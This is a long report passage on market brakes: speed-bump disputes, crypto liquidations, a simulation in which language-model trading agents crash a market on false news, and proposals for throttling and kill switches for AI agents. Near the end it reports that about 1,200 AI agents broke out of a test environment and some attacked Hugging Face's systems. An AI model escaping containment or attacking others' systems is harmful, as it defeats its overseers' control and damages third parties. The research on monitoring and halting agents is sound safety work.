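Firms have fought market brakes in court and before regulators, and they have traded in places where the brakes don't apply. Some price swings have also been too quick or too small to trigger the brakes. The resistance came from firms with money at stake, whose programs carried out strategies that people had chosen. No program is known to have worked against a brake on its own initiative. In the United States, the firms lost most of their legal fights over speed bumps. Gaps in coverage have mattered more, because some of the largest sudden swings of recent years happened where no market-wide brake applied.

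### The fight over IEX's delay

When IEX applied to become an exchange, the dispute centred on the word "immediately". US rules protected a quote only if an incoming order could trade with it immediately, and rivals argued that IEX's quotes could not qualify because orders reached them after a 350-microsecond delay.

Suppose the best bid on the NYSE is $10.00 and IEX displays a bid of $10.01. If IEX's bid is protected, the NYSE can't fill a customer's sell order at $10.00 without first sending it to IEX, where it has to wait out the delay, by which time the bid may be gone. Everyone can ignore an unprotected bid, so protection would bring IEX business that its rivals would otherwise have kept.

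Nasdaq told the SEC that the agency had no authority to protect delayed quotes and that its new reading of the rule would probably fail in court, Markets Media reported. Larry Tabb, a market analyst, complained that firms would have to trade with "phantom quotes". The NYSE objected that IEX's own routing broker, which forwards orders to other exchanges, could skip the delay. The exemption did give IEX's router an advantage, and IEX redesigned its system before the approval so that the router had to wait too.

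The SEC approved IEX in June 2016 and relaxed its reading of "immediately". Its staff limited delays to less than one millisecond.

Within a year, the NYSE's owner asked to put the same delay on NYSE American. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* noted that the company had once fought this feature. When NYSE American's delay began, IEX had only about 0.6 percent of the market's displayed liquidity, according to Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017). The reversal suggests that the original objection was partly commercial, though a company can think a rule is wrong and still not want a rival to be the only one that benefits from it.

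NYSE American's copy of the delay lasted little more than two years. NYSE (2019) announced in November that it would remove the delay and bring back market makers on the trading floor, to improve the exchange's "market quality". NYSE was promoting its new design, so the announcement is weak evidence that the delay had done harm. The announcement fits Zhu's finding that the delay had made little difference.

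### A four-millisecond delay that the SEC refused

In June 2019 Cboe proposed a longer and more one-sided delay for its EDGA exchange. Orders that could trade immediately would wait up to four milliseconds, while market makers could change or cancel their resting orders at once. Cboe wanted to protect market makers from traders who see futures prices move in Chicago and get their orders to New Jersey first. Microwave towers carry price data faster than ordinary fibre, and XTX Markets, a trading firm that supported the plan, said four milliseconds would cancel out the difference.

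Cboe was willing to give up protection for EDGA's quotes, which would have let other exchanges ignore them. The plan still drew broad opposition. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* lists Citadel Securities, the fund manager BlackRock, RBC Capital Markets, and groups representing mutual funds, hedge funds and high-frequency traders. The mutual funds' trade body warned of a "harmful precedent" that would penalize slower investors, according to The TRADE. Fast traders and ordinary investors both opposed the plan because both would have had to wait while market makers decided whether to withdraw their quotes.

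The SEC's *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) describes Cboe's analysis of July 2019 trades in SPY, the S&P 500 fund. When a market maker had tried and failed to cancel a quote, the price often moved sharply in the milliseconds after the trade. Cboe took this as a sign of sniping, but critics replied that a large investor buying on every exchange at once would leave the same pattern.

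Citadel Securities analyzed TSX Alpha, the Canadian exchange with a similar exemption. It found that when large trades used up the shares at one price, 70 to 80 percent of the volume quoted on Alpha disappeared without trading, compared with about 30 percent on exchanges with similar fees and 20 percent on those with the usual fees. Citadel had an interest in the result, but its figure for Alpha is close to the two-thirds that Chen and colleagues found independently.

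Cboe said that only a trial could show whether market makers would pass their savings on to investors. The SEC rejected the proposed delay in February 2020 because the law requires an exchange to prove its case. Cboe had assumed, without evidence, that snipers used microwave links and its market makers used fibre. Its plan also applied the delay to every stock, including those with no related contract in Chicago. This last objection is the most convincing, because it shows that the delay was broader than the problem. Requiring proof is harder on newcomers, who can't collect results from a system they haven't been allowed to run.

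### Citadel's two lawsuits

Citadel Securities then sued the SEC over IEX's D-Limit orders, which move away from a price when IEX's formula predicts the price is about to change. Citadel argued that the orders hurt investors by delaying their trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Flash-Boys Legal Fight Over IEX Product* (2022). Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities and SEC Battle Over Microseconds in IEX Case* reported that Judge Justin Walker told the firm's lawyer at the hearing that Citadel was the one asking a federal agency to stop a private company.

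The appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's approval in July 2022. It relied partly on IEX's finding that 24 percent of its trading took place during the tiny fraction of the day when its warning signal was on. The judges thought such timing required extraordinary luck or technology.

A second case concerned IEX's plan for an options exchange. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. In the ruling, *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rosenbaum (2026) explains why stale prices are a bigger problem for options than for stocks. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but 1.5 million options, so one change in a share price can make hundreds or thousands of quotes out of date. Market makers supply more than 99 percent of the waiting orders.

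IEX planned to combine its delay with software that cancels or reprices a market maker's quote when the share price moves against it. Three options exchanges that compete with IEX supported the challenge by Citadel, which handles about 30 percent of US options trading. CTC, a market maker that competes with Citadel, supported the SEC. Firms had reason to oppose or support the delay depending on whether they win or lose races for stale quotes.

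Citadel's best argument was that IEX's software protects market makers from outdated prices but doesn't protect investors from them. Suppose a market maker offers an option at $2.00. If the share price rises and the option becomes worth $2.10, the software withdraws the offer or raises its price. But if the share price falls and the option becomes worth $1.90, the software leaves the offer in place, and an investor who hasn't seen the fall may pay $2.00.

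The court replied that market makers would update losing quotes anyway, and that the software only helps them do it sooner. It also accepted the SEC's forecast that market makers who face less risk would offer better prices to everyone. The first point is sound, since IEX's software does not create the stale $2.00 offer. The second is a prediction, because market makers receive the benefit directly and investors gain only if competition forces market makers to share it.

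Most of the evidence of harm came from interested parties. Five options market makers told the SEC that sniping was common and costly. One reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce it, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business.

IEX estimated that its software would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options, the figure could reach 0.2 percent, or about 47 seconds. Citadel wanted to know the share of orders affected, a reasonable request because orders bunch together when prices move. But a large share could mean that the software blocks many snipers or that it blocks many ordinary investors. Telling the two groups apart would require examining trades, and the exchange had none before it opened.

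The court rejected all of Citadel's arguments on 29 May 2026. In October the clearing organization OCC (2026) announced that it would handle the new exchange's trades.

| Proposal | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEX becomes a stock exchange | Nasdaq, NYSE, Citadel Securities | Approved in 2016 |
| Cboe's four-millisecond delay | Citadel Securities, BlackRock, fund groups | Refused in 2020 |
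| IEX's D-Limit orders | Citadel Securities | Approved in 2020, upheld in 2022 |
| IEX's options exchange | Citadel Securities, three options exchanges | Approved in 2025, upheld in 2026 |

These rulings establish only that IEX's delays are legal, not that they work well. American judges uphold a regulator's decision if it is reasonable and has enough evidence behind it, even if they would have chosen differently. Ten years after its approval, IEX handles only about 3 percent of US share trading.

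### The case for speed

Defenders of fast trading argue that brakes make prices less accurate. A sniper who buys a stale offer takes money from a market maker, but the purchase also moves the price towards what the share is worth. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that high-frequency traders tended to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary errors. They did this mainly with orders that trade immediately, the kind that speed bumps delay.

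The same study found that these trades predicted price changes only a few seconds ahead, so much of the information would have reached prices soon anyway. Few investors outside the race would notice if it arrived 350 microseconds later. A more serious problem is that displayed quotes can become less dependable, as they did on TSX Alpha.

Slower traders' losses in races weigh against that cost. The court in the options case cited an estimate from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that these losses total about $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. The researchers, including Budish, who had already proposed batch auctions as a remedy, extrapolated that figure from about nine weeks of London trading in 2015. Their data were unusually good because they included failed attempts to trade, but the global total is only a rough estimate.

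The argument about accuracy is much stronger against halts and price limits. The futures limits of March 2020, for example, left investors guessing how far shares would fall. Halts also prevent people from reducing their risk. If the news is real, a halt only postpones their loss and may leave them bearing more of it. These are good reasons to keep halts short and thresholds wide, but they don't apply when prices are wrong because buyers have temporarily disappeared.

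### Moving to a market without the brake

A trader who can't sell in one market may sell something similar in another. Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper on circuit breakers models a large market with a halt rule and a smaller one without it. In the model, traders who fear a halt move to the smaller market, so price swings shrink in the large market and grow in the small one. Anyone who looked only at the large market would overestimate the rule's success.

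Traders can escape a restriction most easily by switching between shares and futures. New York's collar and Korea's sidecar both left futures trading open, so an investor who only wanted protection from a fall could buy it there without using the restricted market. American exchanges therefore coordinate their market-wide halts so that shares, futures and options stop together.

Limit Up-Limit Down originally covered only the regular session from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so its limits did not apply to trading outside those hours. Private venues have traded US shares overnight for about three years, according to the NYSE's chief product officer, Kevin Tyrrell, in EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). Trading outside normal hours grew eightfold as a share of all trading between 2021 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures reported by ABC News.

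The exchanges argued in proposing the new overnight bands that the risk of another Flash Crash was at least as great at night, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The bands are provisional, and the exchanges plan to propose permanent protections after collecting data on overnight trading, according to the LULD Plan submission.

Traders probably did not trade at night mainly to escape the bands. The exchanges want to serve investors in other time zones, and anyone in a hurry to sell would do badly in a market with few buyers. Still, the bands left a gap, and regulators closed the overnight part of it only after years of trading.

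### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade all day, every day, on exchanges that share no circuit breaker. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with higher tariffs, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7 percent by the close, far too little to halt trading. Shortly before 5 p.m. in New York, he announced an additional 100 percent tariff. The regular stock session had ended and index futures were about to close for the weekend, so crypto was one of the few large markets where people could still react.

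Many crypto traders buy with borrowed money. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000, borrows $90,000 and buys $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange automatically sells the bitcoin slightly before the price falls that far. This forced sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down towards the level at which the exchange must sell the next trader's position. The selling cascades as it did in the opening example, except that here the exchanges run the selling rules.

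Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 earlier that day to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of liquidations within 24 hours, the largest total on record, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

That number measures the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. If everyone had borrowed in the same proportion as the trader in the example, they would have put up about $1.9 billion of their own money. But CoinGlass warned that the true total of liquidated positions was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published no more than one liquidation a second.

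Some of the damage came from prices on a single exchange. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders had used USDe as security for loans, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange, which led to further liquidations. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. A price band based on several exchanges could have prevented this.

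Some exchanges had an emergency measure called auto-deleveraging. When nobody would take over a losing position, they closed other traders' profitable positions to cover it. This protected the exchange from going bankrupt, but it didn't stop prices from falling. It also removed positions that some traders were relying on to offset losses elsewhere.

The episode shows what a cascade can do without a shared brake, but it isn't good evidence that brakes drive traders away. People use crypto exchanges for the coins, the borrowing and the long trading hours, and few came to escape stock market halts. No pause would have removed the tariff, but a coordinated one might have let borrowers add money before the exchanges sold their positions. A pause on only one exchange would have sent sellers to the others.

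### Too quick for the brake

Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. To qualify, a price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row and change by more than 0.8 percent in total. A $12 share that fell by one cent ten times in a row within a second would count.

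They argued that trading changes character below about one second, because people are too slow to take part and only machines respond to one another. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realize that a king is in danger.

A 0.8 percent move is less than a sixth of what it takes to reach the edge of a 5 percent price band, and the earlier single-stock breakers allowed even larger moves. Most of these events were therefore far too small to trigger a pause and too fast for a person to stop.

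The count is less alarming than it sounds because it averages about 14 events per trading day across thousands of stocks, and many involved only a few cents. The cause is also in doubt. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) traced most of the similar events in four volatile months to a type of order that trades on one exchange without a check for better prices elsewhere. One large order of this type can exhaust a thin order book without any machines reacting to one another. If so, limiting the size of these orders would help more than any brake on the market.

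High-frequency traders also did not always push prices further. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied the largest ten-second moves on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. When a single stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders on balance bought what others were selling or sold what others were buying. But when several stocks moved sharply at once, they added to the pressure on prices. A brake that monitors one stock at a time cannot distinguish between these cases.

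### Too small for the brake

On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and then returned to about where it had started, all in the 12 minutes between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. No news explained the swing. Over the day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. These figures come from *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the market regulators.

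No market-wide circuit breaker covered trading in the notes themselves. A threshold designed for the stock market would not have helped either, because a yield change of 0.16 points moves the price of a ten-year note by only about 1.4 percent. Shares commonly move that much in a day, but such a move in twelve minutes is extraordinary for a government bond.

Automated trading firms did more than half of the trading. They stayed in the market during the swing but offered smaller quantities, while the banks that also make markets offered worse prices or briefly withdrew. Prices moved in small steps without gaps, so a control like Stop Logic, which responds to a sudden plunge through an empty order book, would have had little to detect.

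The joint report found no single cause, which limits what anyone can conclude about algorithms. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, and many investors were already changing their bets on interest rates. Regulators also lacked a complete record of who traded Treasury notes and began requiring regular reports of those trades only in 2017.

A lower threshold could have caught the swing, but choosing one is difficult. The joint report found only three larger moves within a day since 1998, and major policy announcements caused all three. A rule based on size alone would have stopped trading on those days too, when investors most needed to find a new price.

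## Do exchange pauses hold against trading agents built on language models?

Price bands work best against sudden falls. Trading agents built on language models can cause slightly slower crashes, because each agent may take minutes to reach a decision. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested the US system of price bands and pauses, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), in a simulated market. LULD missed every crash that began with agents selling on false news, but two simpler controls on the agents themselves prevented those crashes.

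The two computer scientists, both at Texas A&M University, began by reviewing 15 published designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer. Seven of the designs came with code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were research prototypes that couldn't send orders to a broker, so the review is weak evidence about commercial products.

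### How three models reacted

The researchers then gave three models 108 market situations, three times each. In every situation the model managed 300 shares of a real company and had to buy, sell or hold. The price change over the previous five minutes ranged from a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise, and the model either had just bought the shares or was already losing 3 percent on them. Half of the situations included an unsourced headline with bad news about the company.

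| Model | Sold on the headline | Reaction to price changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna (Luna) | 77 percent of cases | Never traded |
| deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) | 100 percent | Sold in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall, if already losing money |
| gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini) | 100 percent | Bought in up to 67 percent of cases after falls, if it had just bought; sold in up to 33 percent, if already losing money |

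When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Luna and DeepSeek, the two models tested further, reacted much the same to other kinds of bad news and to a more elaborate prompt with analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice.

The models differed more when the researchers replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three sold every time on a fake press release from 2000. On two of the others, Luna nearly always held its shares and usually answered that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases on one famous hoax, but in 96 percent after the researchers removed a name from the text. It had apparently memorized the hoax, which wouldn't help against a new one.

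### How the agents crashed the market

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100, for an hour. When the price falls below $100, value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of the shortfall. Every 1,000 shares of net selling lower the price by 40 cents, or by up to $2 when prices have been swinging.

If a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, it sells 200 a second. Value traders buy 200 shares a second once the price is $2.50 too low, so the price should stop falling once it is down about 2.5 percent. In the simulation, it fell 2.6 percent.

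The researchers added as many as 800 agents, each with 300 shares. These agents bought and sold as often as the real models had in similar situations. Each agent decided once every 240 seconds, at staggered times. That interval came from TradingAgents, a popular open-source design that took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

Together, the 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the program sold, but after a false headline they sell within about four minutes instead of ten. Selling at up to 500 shares a second should make the price settle about $6 too low, and orders that arrive together by chance can push it lower. The deepest fall averaged about 9.6 percent.

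Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used.

Agents could also worsen a crash without any false news. In another test, a large sale modelled on the 2010 Flash Crash lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, which sold as their losses grew, the price fell 17.3 percent, and with 800 it fell 23.7 percent. Gemini agents deepened the fall only slightly because they bought some shares as the price dropped, and Luna agents had no effect.

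Speeding up the agents did more damage. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the same crash reached 24.6 percent when they decided every two minutes and 35.9 percent when they decided every minute. Faster agents sold again before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales.

### Why the pause never started

In 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents, the price never stayed at the edge of the 5 percent Limit Up-Limit Down band for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average price that sets the band fell along with the price, which lowered the band's floor.

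The agents probably came close to triggering a pause. With LULD on, 400 DeepSeek agents lowered the price by 8.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent without it, so the band must have blocked some sales even though no pause followed. A fall of that size within four minutes is also close to the speed at which a steady decline reaches the band. The simulation leaves out the lag in the real reference price. That lag makes a falling stock reach the band's floor sooner, so the real rule might have paused some of these runs.

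In the crash modelled on 2010, LULD did pause trading about twice per run. The price still fell 12.9 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents, so the pauses removed a little over half of the extra fall that the agents had caused. But the simulated pause is cruder than the real one. The agents' orders wait in sequence, much as program orders do under Korea's sidecar, and the researchers describe no auction to bring in buyers before trading resumes.

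### The two controls that worked

The first control is an automatic freeze. If the price falls by three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement within 60 seconds, the agents can't place new orders for ten minutes. The freeze follows a simple rule, so it doesn't have to wait for a language model.

The second is a set of limits outside the model. No agent may hold more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost 3 percent of a full position must stop trading. The limits use the broker's prices, so false text in the model's input can't change them.

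The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Small sell program | Crash modelled on 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| LULD only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Freeze only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

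The limits were less effective against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything. With limits alone, 6 percent of the runs with the headline still crashed.

The freeze worked mainly because it was so sensitive. By the simulation's numbers, its threshold of three standard deviations is roughly 15 to 25 cents, while LULD's band allows a move of about $5. One agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, so two or three sales close together can trigger the freeze. A market-wide pause that sensitive would be intolerable, but this one acts like a sidecar for AI agents, stopping only them while the value traders keep buying.

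Every agent in these runs had the same controls. If only half of the 400 agents had them, the other half could still crash the market, since 200 uncontrolled DeepSeek agents did so in 92 percent of headline runs. A single broker therefore couldn't protect the market just by putting controls on its own agents.

A third control made agents ignore a headline until a second source confirmed it. This eliminated the effect of the false headline but did not stop agents that sold because prices were falling. The control also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs.

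### The cost in false halts

An hour without any shock shows how often ordinary trading triggers the freeze. The table covers 400 agents.

| Agents | Freezes per calm hour at three standard deviations | At five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so in a calm hour Gemini agents would be unable to trade for about 24 minutes at the stricter setting and 15 at the looser one. Over a full trading day, the stricter setting would cause about 16 false halts in one stock, compared with about 43 LULD pauses a day across the whole US market.

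The looser setting gives up little protection. Combined with the limits, it kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents. But the simulation covers a calm hour with no news or large investors, so a real stock would probably trigger more freezes at either setting.

### Why halting is safer than selling

Wang and Saxena also tried stop orders, which sold an agent's shares at the same 3 percent loss instead of stopping it from trading. With these, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half. The forced sales triggered one another, and the freeze didn't help because the stop orders bypassed it.

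Stopping an agent could trap its owner in a falling stock. To test this, the researchers lowered the stock's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled within 0.1 percent of the new value.

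This result makes holding look better than it is, because the simulated value traders know the correct price at once and always have money to buy. A real price can keep falling for weeks, and owners whose agents have stopped must then decide for themselves whether to sell. Still, the case against automatic selling is strong when many agents hold the same stock and have similar limits.

### How much depends on the assumptions

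The simulated stock is thinly traded, since selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1 percent of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But having that many accounts is far from sufficient, because each would need to hold about $30,000 of the same stock and all would have to react to the same news within minutes.

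The timing of the agents' decisions matters most. When each agent had its own decision interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, although 600 agents still crashed it in 97 percent. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

Giving the agents five investing styles also helped with 200 DeepSeek agents, which then crashed the market in 4 percent of runs. But when told to follow trends, some Luna agents sold on falling prices, which they had never done before, and 400 of them deepened the crash modelled on 2010 from 9.2 to 12.7 percent.

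The agents replayed a table of earlier answers instead of responding to current market conditions, which could have affected the results. To check this, the researchers had Luna make about 10,000 live decisions, and the market crashed as often as it had with the table.

The simulation's assumptions about the other traders are harder to defend. It has no market makers who might withdraw, as many did in 2010, and make a crash worse. It also has no related fund or future through which new buyers could arrive and make a crash milder. The basic mechanism is believable because it needs only many similar sales in a short time, but the numbers of agents shouldn't be read as forecasts.

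### Do language models trade alike?

Agents can sell together without copying one another if they react in the same way to the same information. There is better evidence for these shared reactions than for copying.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary trading algorithms in a simulated market with language models of varying ability. When the models all read the same misleading information, the market became less stable than one whose traders acted at random. More capable models acted more alike, so improving each trader could make the whole market riskier.

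*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found a similar pattern in a minority game, where players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win, so agreeing with others is a mistake. The most advanced models' choices still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while the other players' choices were almost uncorrelated. Compared with a group of 11 players that had no advanced models, the split between the sides was steadier with one and less steady with six. The advanced models herded less when they were the only players, so the effect depends on who else is playing.

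Evidence on whether language models copy others is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings in their input. Both findings can be true, because a model can ignore other traders and still follow a source that thousands of other models also receive.

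Mixing models helps in some situations. In Wang and Saxena's market, a mixture of the three models deepened the crash modelled on 2010 to 12.8 percent, less than the 17.3 percent with DeepSeek alone, because Luna didn't sell in response to falling prices. But 200 mixed agents crashed the market in 92 percent of headline runs, because all three models reacted to the headline by selling.

None of this evidence comes from live trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) calls simultaneous selling by similar agents a plausible risk, and the survey of observability found no study that measured herding among agents in a real market.

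### What officials said in 2026

The Bank of England has given the problem the most public attention. In April it told Parliament that it would test AI agents for herding, and it rejected a committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), said that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could make prices swing more in a crisis. She raised the possibility of new controls that could restrict or halt trading across a whole market if defective AI models set off a collapse. Seers (2026) reported the speech as a change of direction for the Bank, which had for years considered existing rules sufficient. But Breeden presented the controls as a question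 to study, not a plan, and said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for low-risk tasks such as research.

In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Two weeks later, the Bank said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

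Few financial firms give agents much freedom so far. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 46 percent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers all uses of agents, so the share of firms with agents that trade is probably smaller.

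American legislators have concentrated on small investors, who can already connect agents to their brokerage accounts. Senator Mark Warner urged the Treasury in early June to develop rules for agents in finance (*Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent*, Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Three weeks later, seven House Democrats, including Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the agency had studied herding among agents with similar training, and whether agents might act on manipulated information or rumours.

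Another question in the letter was whether the SEC had required limits on the size of each agent's orders and positions. Such limits would contain the damage from a single faulty agent, but an order to sell 300 shares that a customer already owns would fall within almost any of them. In the simulation, hundreds of those orders arriving together caused the crash. A broker could detect such a surge only by watching its agents' combined sales or the market price.

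## How could AI throttling copy market brakes, and where does the copy fail?

Researchers have proposed brakes for AI agents that borrow openly from stock exchanges, although most agents do work that no market price reflects, such as answering customers, writing software, booking travel and buying supplies. Some of the design carries over well, especially fixing the threshold and the response in advance. The copy is weakest where exchanges rely on advantages that AI systems lack, such as a public price that sums up everyone's decisions and traders who have no interest in destroying the market.

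### Proposals for brakes on AI agents

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an automatic control paused futures trading during the Flash Crash because its designers had foreseen that trouble might come too fast for people to react. He concluded that safety functions for advanced AI need to be in place beforehand and run automatically, without depending on people to supervise events as they happen.

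Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, similarly told a European Central Bank forum in Portugal in June 2026 that trading agents act too fast for humans to realistically review each action, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. Kill switches are among the options the Bank is considering. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that the problem will grow, because competition favours agents that act much faster than their overseers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that a flash crash in a market made up of AI agents could spread to the real economy if the two were poorly separated.

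Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer the most detailed design. They imagine a controlled marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another and every channel to the outside world passes through a monitored gate. Software would check for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, or agents producing new tools at an unusual rate.

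The response would grow with the danger. At first the marketplace would charge the fastest agents more per transaction, or limit how often they could call outside software. In the most dangerous cases, it would pause all non-essential agents. Each halt would trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Another option is a tiny tax on every interaction, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions, so that agents can't flood the marketplace at no cost.

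This design is for a network that doesn't exist yet. The closest thing to a test is Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, where freezing agents worked, but that market had a share price to trigger the freeze.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers agents from different companies that meet in one marketplace, such as a household energy market with a few sellers and many shopping agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government.

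1. One retailer lowers its price slightly.
2. A large number of shopping agents notice and switch their customers to it at the same time.
3. The retailer can't cope with the demand and raises its price.
4. The agents all move to the next cheapest retailer, which raises its price too, and the cycle continues.

No agent has malfunctioned or communicated with another. Reid and colleagues list controls that include a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, and tiered circuit breakers that slow or pause agents when too many act alike. They present these as options and make no policy recommendations.

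A delay would need careful design. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents decide to switch at noon. If each has to wait an hour, all 10,000 switch at one o'clock. The retailer may have had an hour's warning, but the crowd is as large as before. A fixed delay could even prolong the cycle if agents commit to a price that has changed by the time the switch takes effect. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to 24 hours and then checks the price again, about 417 switch in the first hour, and the retailer's first price rise can deter the rest. A delay of milliseconds would be too short to help, just as IEX's coil would have been in the Flash Crash.

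### Filling in the parts of a brake

The table compares the American market-wide circuit breaker with what might take the place of each part in a brake for AI agents.

| Part | Market-wide circuit breaker | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The S&P 500 | Actions per minute, spending, messages between agents or new agents created |
| Reference level | The previous day's close | A recent average, or the same hour last week |
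| Scope | All US stocks | One agent and everything it has started, one platform, or all non-essential agents |
| Duration | 15 minutes | A fixed time, or until someone finds the cause |
| Restart rule | An auction in each stock | A review, followed by a gradual return |
| Authority | The exchanges, under a rule approved by the SEC | The operator, the company that runs the model, or a regulator |

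The previous day's close is a good reference level for shares because yesterday's price is usually close to today's. Agents' workloads rise and fall with the time of day and the day of the week, so the workload in the same hour last week would be a better reference. Even that can quickly go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents, and six months later competes with dozens.

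The scope of a throttle is harder to set, because an agent can start other agents. Stopping one may mean stopping all the sub-agents it has created, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that researchers lacked a way to tell when an agent had created one. Suppose an operator limits a coding agent to 60 actions a minute, and the agent starts nine copies of itself. If the limit applies to each agent separately, the ten can together take 600 actions a minute. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore track every task that an agent passes on.

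A pause on non-essential agents also requires a list of essential ones, drawn up before the emergency. An agent that assigns hospital beds would be on it, but many other operators would argue that their agents belonged there too. Any rule for AI agents alone also requires telling them apart from other users, and Korea has the same difficulty telling program trades apart from other trades. An undeclared agent can use a website built for people, as Reid and colleagues point out, and the puzzles that websites use to keep software out are becoming less effective.

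Market halts can be short because traders mainly need time to check prices and find buyers. Finding out why AI agents have misbehaved can take much longer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, so a 15-minute pause would have ended long before anyone knew what to fix.

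The prospect of an open-ended pause might also lead companies that depend on agents to rush work through beforehand, just as the prospect of a long market lockout seems to have made people sell faster. A short automatic pause that ends unless a named official renews it would limit both problems.

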